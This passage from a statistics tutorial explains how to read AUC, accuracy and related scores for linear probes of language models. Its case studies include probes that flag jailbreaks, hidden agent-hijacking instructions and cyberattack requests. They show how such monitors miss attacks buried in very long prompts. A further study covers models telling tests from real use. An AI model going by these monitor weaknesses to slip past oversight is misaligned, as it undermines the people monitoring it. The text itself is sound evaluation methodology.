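Some limits hold even if a probe's scores are not normally distributed or the two classes have different spreads. Let a be the probe's highest balanced accuracy at any threshold, where balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. If the classes are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Then J = 2a − 1 is the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal.

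No point of the curve is more than J above the diagonal, so at every threshold

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + J

and the true positive rate cannot exceed 1. The curve therefore stays out of a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, whose two sides along the edges have length 1 − J. The triangle's area is (1 − J)²/2, and the whole square has an area of 1, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2 = 1/2 + J − J²/2

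If the curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, the AUC is at least the best balanced accuracy, a. This is because the curve must lie on or above the two lines that join its best point to the bottom left and top right corners, and the area under those lines is (1 + J)/2, which equals a.

If the ROC curve is not concave, the AUC can be lower than the accuracy. Suppose a probe labels 75% of each class correctly, but on each side of its threshold it ranks the negatives above the positives. The only correctly ordered pairs are those with the positive above the threshold and the negative below it, so the AUC is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. This pattern would be strange in practice, though small test sets often produce curves with minor dips.

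Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the upper limit on AUC to describe how well any detector could separate human from machine-written text. Their J is the largest that any detector could reach, known as the total variation distance. They state that the best possible detector attains the limit, but in general it does so only at one threshold, and its AUC stays lower. When J is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, but normally distributed scores give an AUC of 0.57. To reach the limit, a probe must rank a share J of the positives above every negative and a share J of the negatives below every positive, and order the rest no better than chance.

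A reader who knows only the AUC can reverse the inequality:

J ≥ 1 − √(2·(1 − AUC))

If the AUC is 0.75, J is at least 0.29, so some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 65%. The table gives the possible range for several AUC values.

| AUC | Lowest possible best accuracy | Best accuracy with normal scores | Highest possible, if the curve is concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% | 57% | 60% |
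| 0.75 | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 78% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

The first column of accuracies guarantees that a good threshold exists. The researcher still has to find it on data other than the test set, and the best threshold may be different on new data. The guarantee also depends on the true AUC, which a small test set estimates imprecisely, so with a small test set it is safer to start from the lower end of the AUC's confidence interval.

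### Two scores from 2026

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports probe results in d-prime. He studied whether six open language models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, represent the difference between German texts written by people and by AI. For each model he trained linear probes on representations from two thirds of the way through the network. The median d-prime was 1.35 for chat messages cut to 25 words, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. If the scores are normally distributed, a d-prime of 1.35 corresponds to an accuracy of 75% and 2.66 to 91%.

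The third figure is harder to convert because it is close to the highest value the test could give. A perfect AUC of 1 would make d-prime infinite, so Laubrock capped the AUC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the number of texts in the smaller class. With 119 human summaries, the cap is 0.996 and the highest possible d-prime is 3.73. A result of 3.70 means the probe ordered nearly all the pairs correctly, and the true separation could be much larger. With only 38 human newspaper segments, the highest possible d-prime is 3.14, so a perfect probe on the newspapers would appear to do worse than the actual probe did on the textbooks.

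D-prime suited this study because the chats included 239 AI messages and only 61 human ones, and because Laubrock also wanted to compare the probes with the models' own answers, which were extremely lopsided. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which keeps its balanced accuracy near 50% however well it can distinguish AI texts from human ones. Laubrock therefore calculated AUC from the relative probability that a model gave to "AI" and "human" as answers, and converted it to d-prime.

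On this scale, most of the answers were near or below zero. The lowest value for the chats was −1.09, for the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.22. In 78% of pairs, this model rated the human message as more likely to be AI-written than the AI message, even though a probe could separate the chats moderately well. A classifier that used only word frequencies had a d-prime of 1.73 on the same chats, higher than the median probe, so the size of the probe's signal does not show that the network had done anything sophisticated.

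In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields around one man's head while he silently repeated digits shown on a screen. A small neural network trained on 10,000 trials correctly identified the digit in 22.6% of 1,000 new trials, compared with a chance level of 10% for ten classes.

Kwon and colleagues ran a permutation test with 100,000 shuffles, and none matched the real score. The p-value was therefore about 0.00001, the lowest the test could produce. With 1,000 shuffles, the same signal would have given a p-value of about 0.001. An accuracy of 12.3% would have been enough to pass their test at the 1% level.

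We can again measure the signal in bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. If the network's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, an accuracy of 22.6% gives 0.10 bits, about as much as a two-class probe with an accuracy of 68%. A device that received only the network's best guess would need at least 34 independent trials to identify a digit reliably, even if it combined them ideally. At 1.5 seconds per trial, that is almost a minute per digit. The score is far too low for communication, but it leaves plenty of room for the better methods that the data set is meant to encourage. The digits were visible on the screen, so part of the signal may come from seeing them.

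### Deciding what counts as large

Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For normal scores, these values correspond to accuracies of 54%, 60% and 66%. A probe with a d of 0.8, a "large" effect, therefore gets about a third of a balanced test set wrong. Cohen warned that the labels depend on the field and the method, and recommended them only where nothing better was available. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005), which compares measures of how well forensic assessments predict behaviour, urges researchers to give numbers instead of verbal labels.

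A probe's intended use provides a better standard. Suppose a team wants an alarm that catches 90% of the positives while flagging only 1% of the negatives. With equal-variance normal scores, this requires a d-prime of z(0.90) + z(0.99), or 3.61, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.995. Under the same assumption, a probe with a balanced accuracy of 90% would catch only 59% of the positives at a false positive rate of 1%. But an accuracy of 55% might worry someone checking whether the wording of a test gives away its answers.

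A weak signal can also be useful if the probe can score many samples from the same case. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account whose owner may be a person or a bot. A single post may be almost impossible to classify, but all the posts from an account have the same label. Averaging n independent scores leaves the distance between the class means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n, so it multiplies d-prime by √n. If d-prime is 0.25 for a single post (55% accuracy), it is 2.5 for the average of 100 posts (89% accuracy).

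Correlations between the scores can remove most of this gain. If the scores of posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1 within each class, 100 posts are only as informative as about nine independent ones. The accuracy is then 65%, and more posts would barely raise it. The scores of tokens within a text are likely to be correlated too, so a researcher who plans to average a probe's scores over a text should measure accuracy on whole texts. Even without correlations, a very small d-prime requires a lot of data. In the lie-detection experiment, where d-prime was 0.03, distinguishing matches from mismatches with 75% accuracy would require averaging about 2,000 reaction times, all from matches or all from mismatches.

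The researcher should choose the smallest effect that matters before collecting the data, because that effect determines how large the test has to be. Zerweck and colleagues planned their first experiment around a difference in d-prime of 0.25 between the direct and indirect tasks, and had 18 people complete 256 trials of each. For a probe with an accuracy near 50%, about 2,400 independent test items give a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points. If the smallest useful accuracy is 55%, a score of 52% on such a test is significantly better than chance, but its interval, from 50% to 54%, rules out a useful signal. A score of 54% doesn't settle whether the signal is useful, since the true accuracy could be on either side of 55%.

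## What does AUC show that accuracy misses, and where does it mislead?

Subtracting 0.25 from all ten scores in the opening example doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 0.72. But the threshold is still 0.5, and only one positive (now 0.65) and one negative (now 0.55) remain above it. The probe now labels one of the five positives and four of the five negatives correctly, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the probe had found nothing, although lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore the accuracy to 70%.

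Because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, it can reveal a signal that accuracy misses when the threshold is badly placed, as it did with the EEG scenes. For the same reason, a high AUC doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a threshold that works.

### When the scores move and the threshold stays

A new writing style would cause a uniform shift like this if it moved every representation by the same vector v. The probe's score is w·h + b, so adding v to every representation h adds w·v to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, but the old threshold may now be much too high or too low.

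Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested what happens to a truth probe when the style of its input changes. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet English. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four registers. Each test set therefore had 200 items, half of them correct. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, one of four language models they probed:

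| Register | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best threshold | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

In the results of Mishra and colleagues, the best thresholds varied widely between registers, but the ranking also got worse, and that lowered accuracy more. Their paper concludes that "The ranking survives a register shift, and the score scale does not." Averaged over the four models, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell 9.4 points, from 70.3% on textbook prose to 60.8% on the other registers. With the best threshold for each condition, it still fell 7.6 points, so the threshold explains only about a fifth of the drop. Even that fifth is uncertain, because the team picked the best thresholds on the same 200 items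 that they scored. They also picked the best layer separately for each register. When they chose one layer using textbook data alone, the average fall in AUC grew from 0.095 to 0.16.

Moving the threshold from 0.04 to 0.97 changes the predictions only for examples that score between those values. Many of these probes' scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so even a move this large could change few predictions.

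Such extreme scores also cause poor calibration, which AUC does not measure. A logistic regression's output can be read as a probability only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the statements scored 0.9 are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For these probes it averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the scores with a logistic curve fitted on part of the held-out data reduced it to 0.135. The AUC stayed the same because an increasing curve does not change the order of the scores.

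The threshold mattered more in a study of malicious prompts. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 17 data sets. Some contained ordinary requests, and others requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. For each data set, Fomin trained a probe on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Over all the left-out prompts, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.912.

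Fomin chose a threshold using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, and recall is the true positive rate. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It was 0.793 at a threshold of 0.5 and peaked at 0.848 at a threshold of 0.01. The best threshold for F1 is normally below 0.5. If the scores were true probabilities, it would be half of the best F1, or 0.42. A best threshold of 0.01 means that many malicious prompts of an unfamiliar kind scored close to zero but still higher than most of the harmless ones.

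The best threshold was 0.01 for two of the data sets and 0.73 for another. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on a collection of emails and other documents with hidden instructions, but by less than one point on two other data sets. To choose a threshold for prompts it has never seen, a team that deploys such a probe needs labelled examples from the place where the probe will run. The AUC doesn't measure how different those examples will be.

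### When one class is rare

On an unbalanced test set, accuracy can hide a signal even at the best possible threshold. Suppose that 20% of the examples are positive and that the scores of both classes are normal with a d-prime of 1. The AUC is 0.76, as it would be at any other base rate. To find the best accuracy, put the negatives' mean at 0 and the positives' mean at 1. The probe should label an example positive only when the evidence for "positive" outweighs the 4-to-1 odds against it, which happens above a score of

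0.5 + ln(4) = 1.89

Only 18.8% of the positives and 3.0% of the negatives score that high, so the accuracy is

0.2 × 0.188 + 0.8 × 0.970 = 81.4%

When 20% of the examples are positive, always answering "no" scores 80%. A signal that would give 69% accuracy on a balanced task, 19 points above chance, adds only 1.4 points to that score. With 5% positives, the best accuracy is 95.01%, compared with 95% for always answering "no". The probe still orders the examples as well as before, but its accuracy barely improves because, when positives are this rare, almost any "yes" is more likely to be wrong than right.

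If the researcher instead keeps the threshold halfway between the two means, accuracy is 69% at every base rate. On the set with 20% positives, that is 11 points lower than the 80% accuracy from labeling every example negative.

AUC can show that one model ranks cases better than another despite having lower accuracy, but it doesn't show how often either model's answers are right. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports an example from questions about medical images. Qwen3.8-27B ranked findings on CT scans better than a model called d1, with an AUC of 0.668 against 0.615. But its accuracy was only 27.7%, against 53.5%, because it answered "yes" to 88% of the questions. These figures imply that "yes" was the correct answer to at least 16% of the questions, and to at most 21% if the model did better than guessing. Always answering "no"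 would therefore have scored about 80%, far more than either model.

AUC is independent of the base rate only if the mix of examples within each class stays the same. When researchers make a test set more realistic by adding negatives, they usually add easy ones. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.70 against a set of hard negatives, and someone adds nine times as many easy negatives, all of which score below every positive. The AUC rises to 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97, although the probe is no better at separating positives from the hard negatives.

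### Reading the two numbers together

On a balanced task, a researcher who reports both numbers will get one of four combinations:

| Accuracy | AUC | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe orders the examples well, and its threshold suits the test data |
| Near 50% | High | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| High | Near 0.5 | The classes differ in a way that a single ordering doesn't capture, or the test set is small and the accuracy is luck |
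| Near 50% | Near 0.5 | The probe found nothing on this test, whether the fault lies with the signal, the probe or the amount of data |

Because AUC is usually higher than accuracy for the same signal, the way to spot a bad threshold is to compare the probe's actual accuracy with the accuracy its AUC would imply if the scores were normally distributed, Φ(z(AUC)/√2). For Llama-3-8B on textbook prose, an AUC of 0.808 implies 73%, and the probe scored 74%. For Gemma-2-2B on patient language, an AUC of 0.739 implies 67%, and the probe scored 61%. That shortfall suggests a misplaced threshold, though with 200 items the accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The limits derived earlier guarantee that a better threshold exists when the AUC is high, so the remedy is to choose a new one on separate labelled data and score the probe again.

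High accuracy with an AUC near 0.5 is rarer, but it can arise when the classes have the same average score and different spreads. Suppose both averages are zero and the positives' standard deviation is three times the negatives'. A random positive is as likely to score below a random negative as above it, so the AUC is 0.5. But 30% of the positives and only 6% of the negatives score above a threshold set at 1.57 times the negatives' standard deviation, which gives an accuracy of 62%. The ROC curve runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so plotting it reveals the signal even though the two areas cancel in the AUC. On an unbalanced task, the first thing to check is the base rate, because a probe that always gives the same answer can also have high accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

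### Thresholds that nobody would use

AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 1. A probe used as an alarm on millions of harmless requests may only be usable at a false positive rate below 1%. That range covers one hundredth of the plot, so it adds only 0.01 to the AUC if the probe catches every positive there, and nothing if it catches none.

For normal scores with equal spread, the share of positives that a probe catches at a false positive rate f is

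true positive rate = Φ(d-prime − z(1 − f))

An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d-prime of 1.99. At a false positive rate of 1%, where z(0.99) is 2.33, the probe therefore detects Φ(1.99 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.34), or 37%, of the positives. The table lists other cases.

| AUC | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.92 | 76% | 37% | 13% |
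| 0.97 | 92% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

If the scores aren't assumed to be normally distributed, the AUC barely limits how many positives a probe catches at a low false positive rate. One probe might rank 84% of the positives above every negative and scatter the rest at random among the negatives. Its AUC is 0.84 + 0.16/2 = 0.92, and it catches 84% of the positives at a false positive rate of 1%. Another might rank 84% of the negatives below every positive and scatter the rest at random among the positives. Its AUC is also 0.92, but it catches only 6% of the positives at the same false positive rate, because the negatives it confuses with positives score as high as the positives. The second case could easily arise with a cyberattack detector that can't tell an attack from a security lecture.

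Fomin reports an AUC of 0.912 and also gives detection rates at fixed false positive rates. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 4.4% of the prompts in the purely harmless data sets, it caught between 63% and 95% of the attacks, depending on their type. At 0.4%, it caught between 12% and 46%. The AUC alone also doesn't show how the probe compares with other detectors at a given false positive rate. At 3%, the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules), while LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 29%. At 0.4%, the probe caught 20% of them, while another Meta classifier, PromptGuard 2, caught 49%.

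Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. On a test set with 100 negatives, a single false positive raises the measured rate from 0% to 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 independent negatives and get no false positives.

A partial AUC measures the area under the curve only up to a chosen false positive rate. But somebody still has to choose that limit, and a deployed probe will run at one threshold anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure. It tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini's users. The main score is a weighted average of error rates at a fixed threshold. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary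 prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are harmless questions about cybersecurity that look like attacks.

They set the threshold on validation data, which contained short ordinary prompts and short attacks. To minimise the weighted error on this data, they lower the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least ten points of detected attacks. They stop where the slope of the ROC curve falls to 10, close to its left edge.

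The weights imply how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, given how common attacks are. If a share p of all traffic consists of attacks, and a missed attack is c times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is proportional to p·c × (share missed) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). A ratio of 1 to 10 between the weights then implies that c = (1 − p)/(10p). If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Someone with a different view of the harms, or of how common attacks are, should use different weights and might prefer a different probe. Using AUC also involves a choice of weights, but an implicit one.

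After fixing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on data from other sources, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. None of the probes in this table had been trained on prompts that long.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
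| Highest-scoring tokens only | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

On short prompts, the three probes differ by only a few points. On long ones, averaging dilutes a brief attack with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so almost every score falls below the threshold. Taking the maximum has the opposite effect, because more tokens mean more chances for one to score high by accident. An AUC computed on the long prompts alone might have been respectable even for the two probes that failed, because AUC does not hold the threshold fixed. In production, however, the same threshold has to work for both short and long prompts.

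### Comparisons within a question and between questions

When a test set contains several answers to each of many questions, nearly all of the comparisons behind a pooled AUC pair answers to different questions. The AUC therefore depends mostly on comparisons such as whether a correct answer about chemistry scores higher than a wrong answer about history. Researchers often want to know instead whether the probe can tell the right answer to a question from the wrong answers to the same question.

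Pooled AUC can be higher or lower than the AUC within individual questions. Suppose a language model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and a test set has equal numbers of answers to easy and hard questions. A probe that recognises only whether a question is easy gives the same high score to every answer to an easy question and the same low score to every answer to a hard one. Easy questions account for 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. With ties counted as half, the pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.90, but the AUC within any one question is 0.5, which is chance level.

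Suppose a probe always scores the right answer one point above the wrong one, but the general level of the scores varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5. The probe orders the answers to each question perfectly. But the difference between the score of a right answer to one question and that of a wrong answer to another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5√2, so the pooled AUC is only about 0.56.

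Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided the problem by computing their measure, K, separately for each question. They wanted to know whether language models contain factual knowledge that doesn't appear in their output. They sampled 1,000 answers from a model for each of about 1,700 questions, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and used another language model to mark each answer right or wrong. K is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, and they averaged it over the questions. They compared a linear probe with scores based on the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of "True" when the model is asked if the answer is correct.

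One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine with the same number. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which gave eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them put three of the eight pairs in the correct order. Ranking them by the probability of "True" got five correct, and K counted a tie as a failure, whereas AUC would have counted it as half a correct pair. Ranking them by the probe's score got all eight correct.

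The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", and it gave "Volvo" 0.080. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have labelled all six answers as incorrect. Its accuracy would have been four out of six, the same as that of a classifier that rejects everything, even though it ranked both correct answers above the four incorrect ones.

On average, the probe's K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. But a high K doesn't mean the right answer ranks first. If one right answer is compared with 100 wrong ones and ranks below just one of them, K is 0.99 and the top answer is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also report K*, the share of questions for which every pair is in the right order. When they used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers, the chosen answer was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. A perfect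 picker would have reached 44.3%.

The right comparison depends on how the probe will be used. A probe that chooses the best of several answers to one question only has to rank them correctly, so the general level of its scores doesn't matter. A probe used as an alarm applies one threshold to answers from every question, so score differences between questions do matter and a pooled measure is appropriate. The pool should contain examples in the same proportions as the alarm's actual use.

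In the malicious-prompt benchmark, 11 of the 17 data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. From the sizes of the data sets, we can calculate that only 2% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC of 0.912 compare two prompts from the same data set. The other 98% also compare scores from different probes, because Fomin trained a new probe for each left-out data set, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The separate AUCs for the six mixed data sets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

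### A study that confused the two

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored answers by how far their representations lie along a single direction. They found the direction by averaging, over 50 science questions, the difference between the representation of the right answer and those of the wrong ones. They then used the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B to score 1,999 answers to 500 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The AUC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 when they scored each answer by the average log-probability that the model gives to its words.

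The first version of the paper wrongly claims that an AUC of 0.693 means the right answer outscores all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, compared with 33.3% by chance. AUC is the share of all pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher, and only one in 500 of those pairs compares answers to the same question. The chance level is also wrong, because a right answer competing with three wrong ones would outscore them all 25% of the time by luck.

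Elsewhere, the paper reports the correct quantity, which is how often the right answer scores higher than all the others. For the same model, picking the highest-scoring answer was correct on 61.1% of test questions using the direction and 41.0% using the log-probability.

These numbers are lower than 69.3%, but higher than the pooled AUCs suggest. If every score were drawn independently from one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, a scorer with an AUC of 0.693 would pick the right answer 46% of the time, and one with an AUC of 0.578 would pick it 33% of the time. To pick it 61.1% of the time, a scorer would need an AUC of about 0.80 within questions. The pooled AUCs are probably lower because answers to the same question tend to score high or low together, which adds noise to the pooled AUC but doesn't affect which of those answers scores highest.

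This problem should affect log-probability especially. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the method, called cloze scoring, in which the model is given the question followed by one option, without the alternatives. A right answer made of rare words then gets a low score, and may score below a wrong but more commonly worded answer to another question. By the same normal calculation, picking the right option 41.0% of the time requires an AUC of about 0.65 within questions, well above 0.578.

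Armstrong and colleagues present the pooled AUC of 0.693 as evidence that the direction can detect individual false answers. A pooled measure suits that purpose, but the result is weak. Only a quarter of the test answers were right, so calling every answer wrong gives an accuracy of 75%. With normally distributed scores and the best threshold, an AUC of 0.693 would give 75.8%. The researchers say that the method is not a reliable detector on its own.

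### AUC below 0.5

An AUC far below 0.5, like the EEG classifier's 28% on new people, shows that the scores contain information but rank the two classes in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.365 into 0.635.

Mishra and colleagues compared their probes with other scores, including the model's uncertainty while it wrote an answer, on the assumption that uncertain answers are more often wrong. For Llama-3-8B, this score had an AUC of 0.598 on textbook prose, 0.497 on clinical notes, 0.387 on patient language and 0.365 on colloquial language. Reversing the score would help with the last two and hurt with the first. Someone who reversed it wherever the AUC fell below 0.5 would report an AUC of about 0.6 in three of the four registers and miss the main finding, that the relation between uncertainty and error changes direction with the style of writing. Researchers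 should choose the sign on training data and keep it fixed for testing. Allowing either sign after seeing the test results also doubles the chance of a false positive.

### Precision and recall

When positives are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If the base rate is p,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take the normal-score probe with an AUC of 0.92, which catches 37% of the positives at a false positive rate of 1%. On a balanced test set, 97% of its alarms are correct. If one example in 1,000 is positive, only 3.5% are, which means 27 false alarms for every real case. Its ROC curve is the same in both situations.

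A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is chance on a balanced task but excellent when 1% of examples are positive. This makes AUPRCs hard to compare between data sets with different base rates. In the malicious-prompt benchmark, the data set with the lowest AUC, 0.655, did not have the lowest AUPRC. Because 95% of its prompts were malicious, even random scores would have had an AUPRC of about 0.95.

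In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) study OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Covering part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe had an AUC of 0.972 but an AUPRC of only 0.352.

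The AUPRC is probably about ten times its chance level, even though it is much lower than the AUC. Mahato and Ren don't state that chance level, which equals the share of steps that are positive, but a much weaker monitor with an AUC of 0.585 had an AUPRC of 0.035, which suggests a share of about 3%. Neither metric measures how often the alarm goes off, which would matter to an operator. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with an unobstructed camera, the probe raised 3.3 separate warnings per run on those same runs. Some of these may have been correct, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 unobstructed runs in the main experiment, but that is still too many warnings for an operator to act on.

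## Can a high score arise without the signal?

The tests for luck described so far apply to a single probe that the researcher fixes in advance and scores once on independent examples. Many probing studies instead report the best of dozens of layers, test a probe on examples that almost any direction would separate, or have related examples in both the training and test data. A probe can then reach a high AUC without having found the property it is named after.

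### The best of many layers

Suppose a model has 25 layers, none of which contains the signal. A researcher trains a probe on each layer and tests all of them on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Each AUC has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.058. The largest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected AUC of the best layer is

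0.5 + 1.97 × 0.058 = 0.61

A single layer needs an AUC of 0.595 to pass the 5% test, and the probability that at least one of 25 layers passes by chance is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. To bring this back to 5%, the researcher must require an AUC of about 0.67 from the best layer. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of layers, gives almost the same threshold. If the researcher also tries ten token positions at each layer, there are 250 probes, and the best has an expected AUC of 0.66.

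In a real model, the layers' AUCs are correlated. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to the representation it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar representations and their probes make similar errors. If all 25 layers were identical, choosing the best one would not inflate the AUC. If the AUCs of any two layers have a correlation of r, the best layer's expected excess over 0.5 is √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent layers. Its expected AUC is then 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.54 for a correlation of 0.9.

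Nobody knows this correlation beforehand, but a permutation test can account for it if every shuffle repeats the whole search. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a direction that separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, this way. Vicidomini used 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted the representation of each false statement from that of its true partner, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. The labels only determined which end of the direction counted as true. The best of 29 layers reached an AUC of 0.938 in a cross-validation that kept the two statements of each pair in the same fold. To build the null distribution, Vicidomini swapped the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeated the procedure, including the scan of all 29 layers, 200 times.

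With these meaningless labels, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the runs. (The formula for independent layers gives an average of 0.62. Correlation between layers would explain the lower figure, although the pairing of the statements also affects it.) No run reached 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201. If Vicidomini had shuffled the labels only at the winning layer, the null distribution would not have accounted for the search across layers and would have been too narrow.

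The threshold applies only to the data set that produced it. On 250 harder pairs from two public data sets, the direction had an AUC of 0.638, which is below the threshold for the 45 pairs. It was still higher than the AUC from each of the 200 shuffles of those 250 pairs, because the score varies less by chance when there are more pairs.

### A table of best layers

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined whether open language models distinguish a test from real use. For each model and layer, they took the difference between the average representations of evaluation prompts and deployment prompts, and used it as a probe's direction. They then scored questions from a set about whether the model's developers are currently overseeing it. Their table covers 36 model versions, including these four:

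| Model | Layers | AUC of best layer | Mean AUC of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 15 | 0.860 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 47 | 0.810 | 0.506 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 33 | 0.755 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 31 | 0.595 | 0.486 |

These rows include the highest and lowest best-layer AUCs in the table. For 25 of the 36 versions, the mean AUC over all layers was within 0.05 of chance, and for 12 it was below 0.5. Nayan and colleagues interpret a large gap between the best layer's AUC and the mean as a sign that a few layers hold the signal. Picking the best layer from a set of uninformative ones would also produce a gap.

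Luck can produce a larger gap when there are fewer questions. Nayan and colleagues used a subset of the full 400 questions but do not give its size, and they do not compare the best layer with a null distribution. If the subset was balanced and contained 100 questions, the 5% threshold for the best of several dozen independent layers is about 0.67, and 34 of the 36 versions pass. If it was balanced and contained 40, the threshold is between 0.75 and 0.78, and only about six pass.

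The position of the best layer is another clue to whether a high score reflects a signal. Nayan and colleagues also tested ten Gemma models on a second data set, which separates the format of a prompt from its purpose. The best layer was the same on both data sets in only two of the ten models. It moved from layer 46 to layer 2 in the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and from layer 13 to layer 33 in Gemma 3 4B Instruct. If the signal were confined to a few layers, the best layer should have moved less. The best layer did stay within two layers of its original position when the team reworded the first set of questions, but a layer that scored well by chance on those questions would probably also score well on reworded versions of them.

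The models may still have the information. A logistic regression that the team trained on the questions themselves had an AUC of 0.996 for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The best-layer scores of the other probes are in doubt, and a permutation test that included the layer scan would show how much of each score could come from searching over layers.

### Studies that found little selection bias

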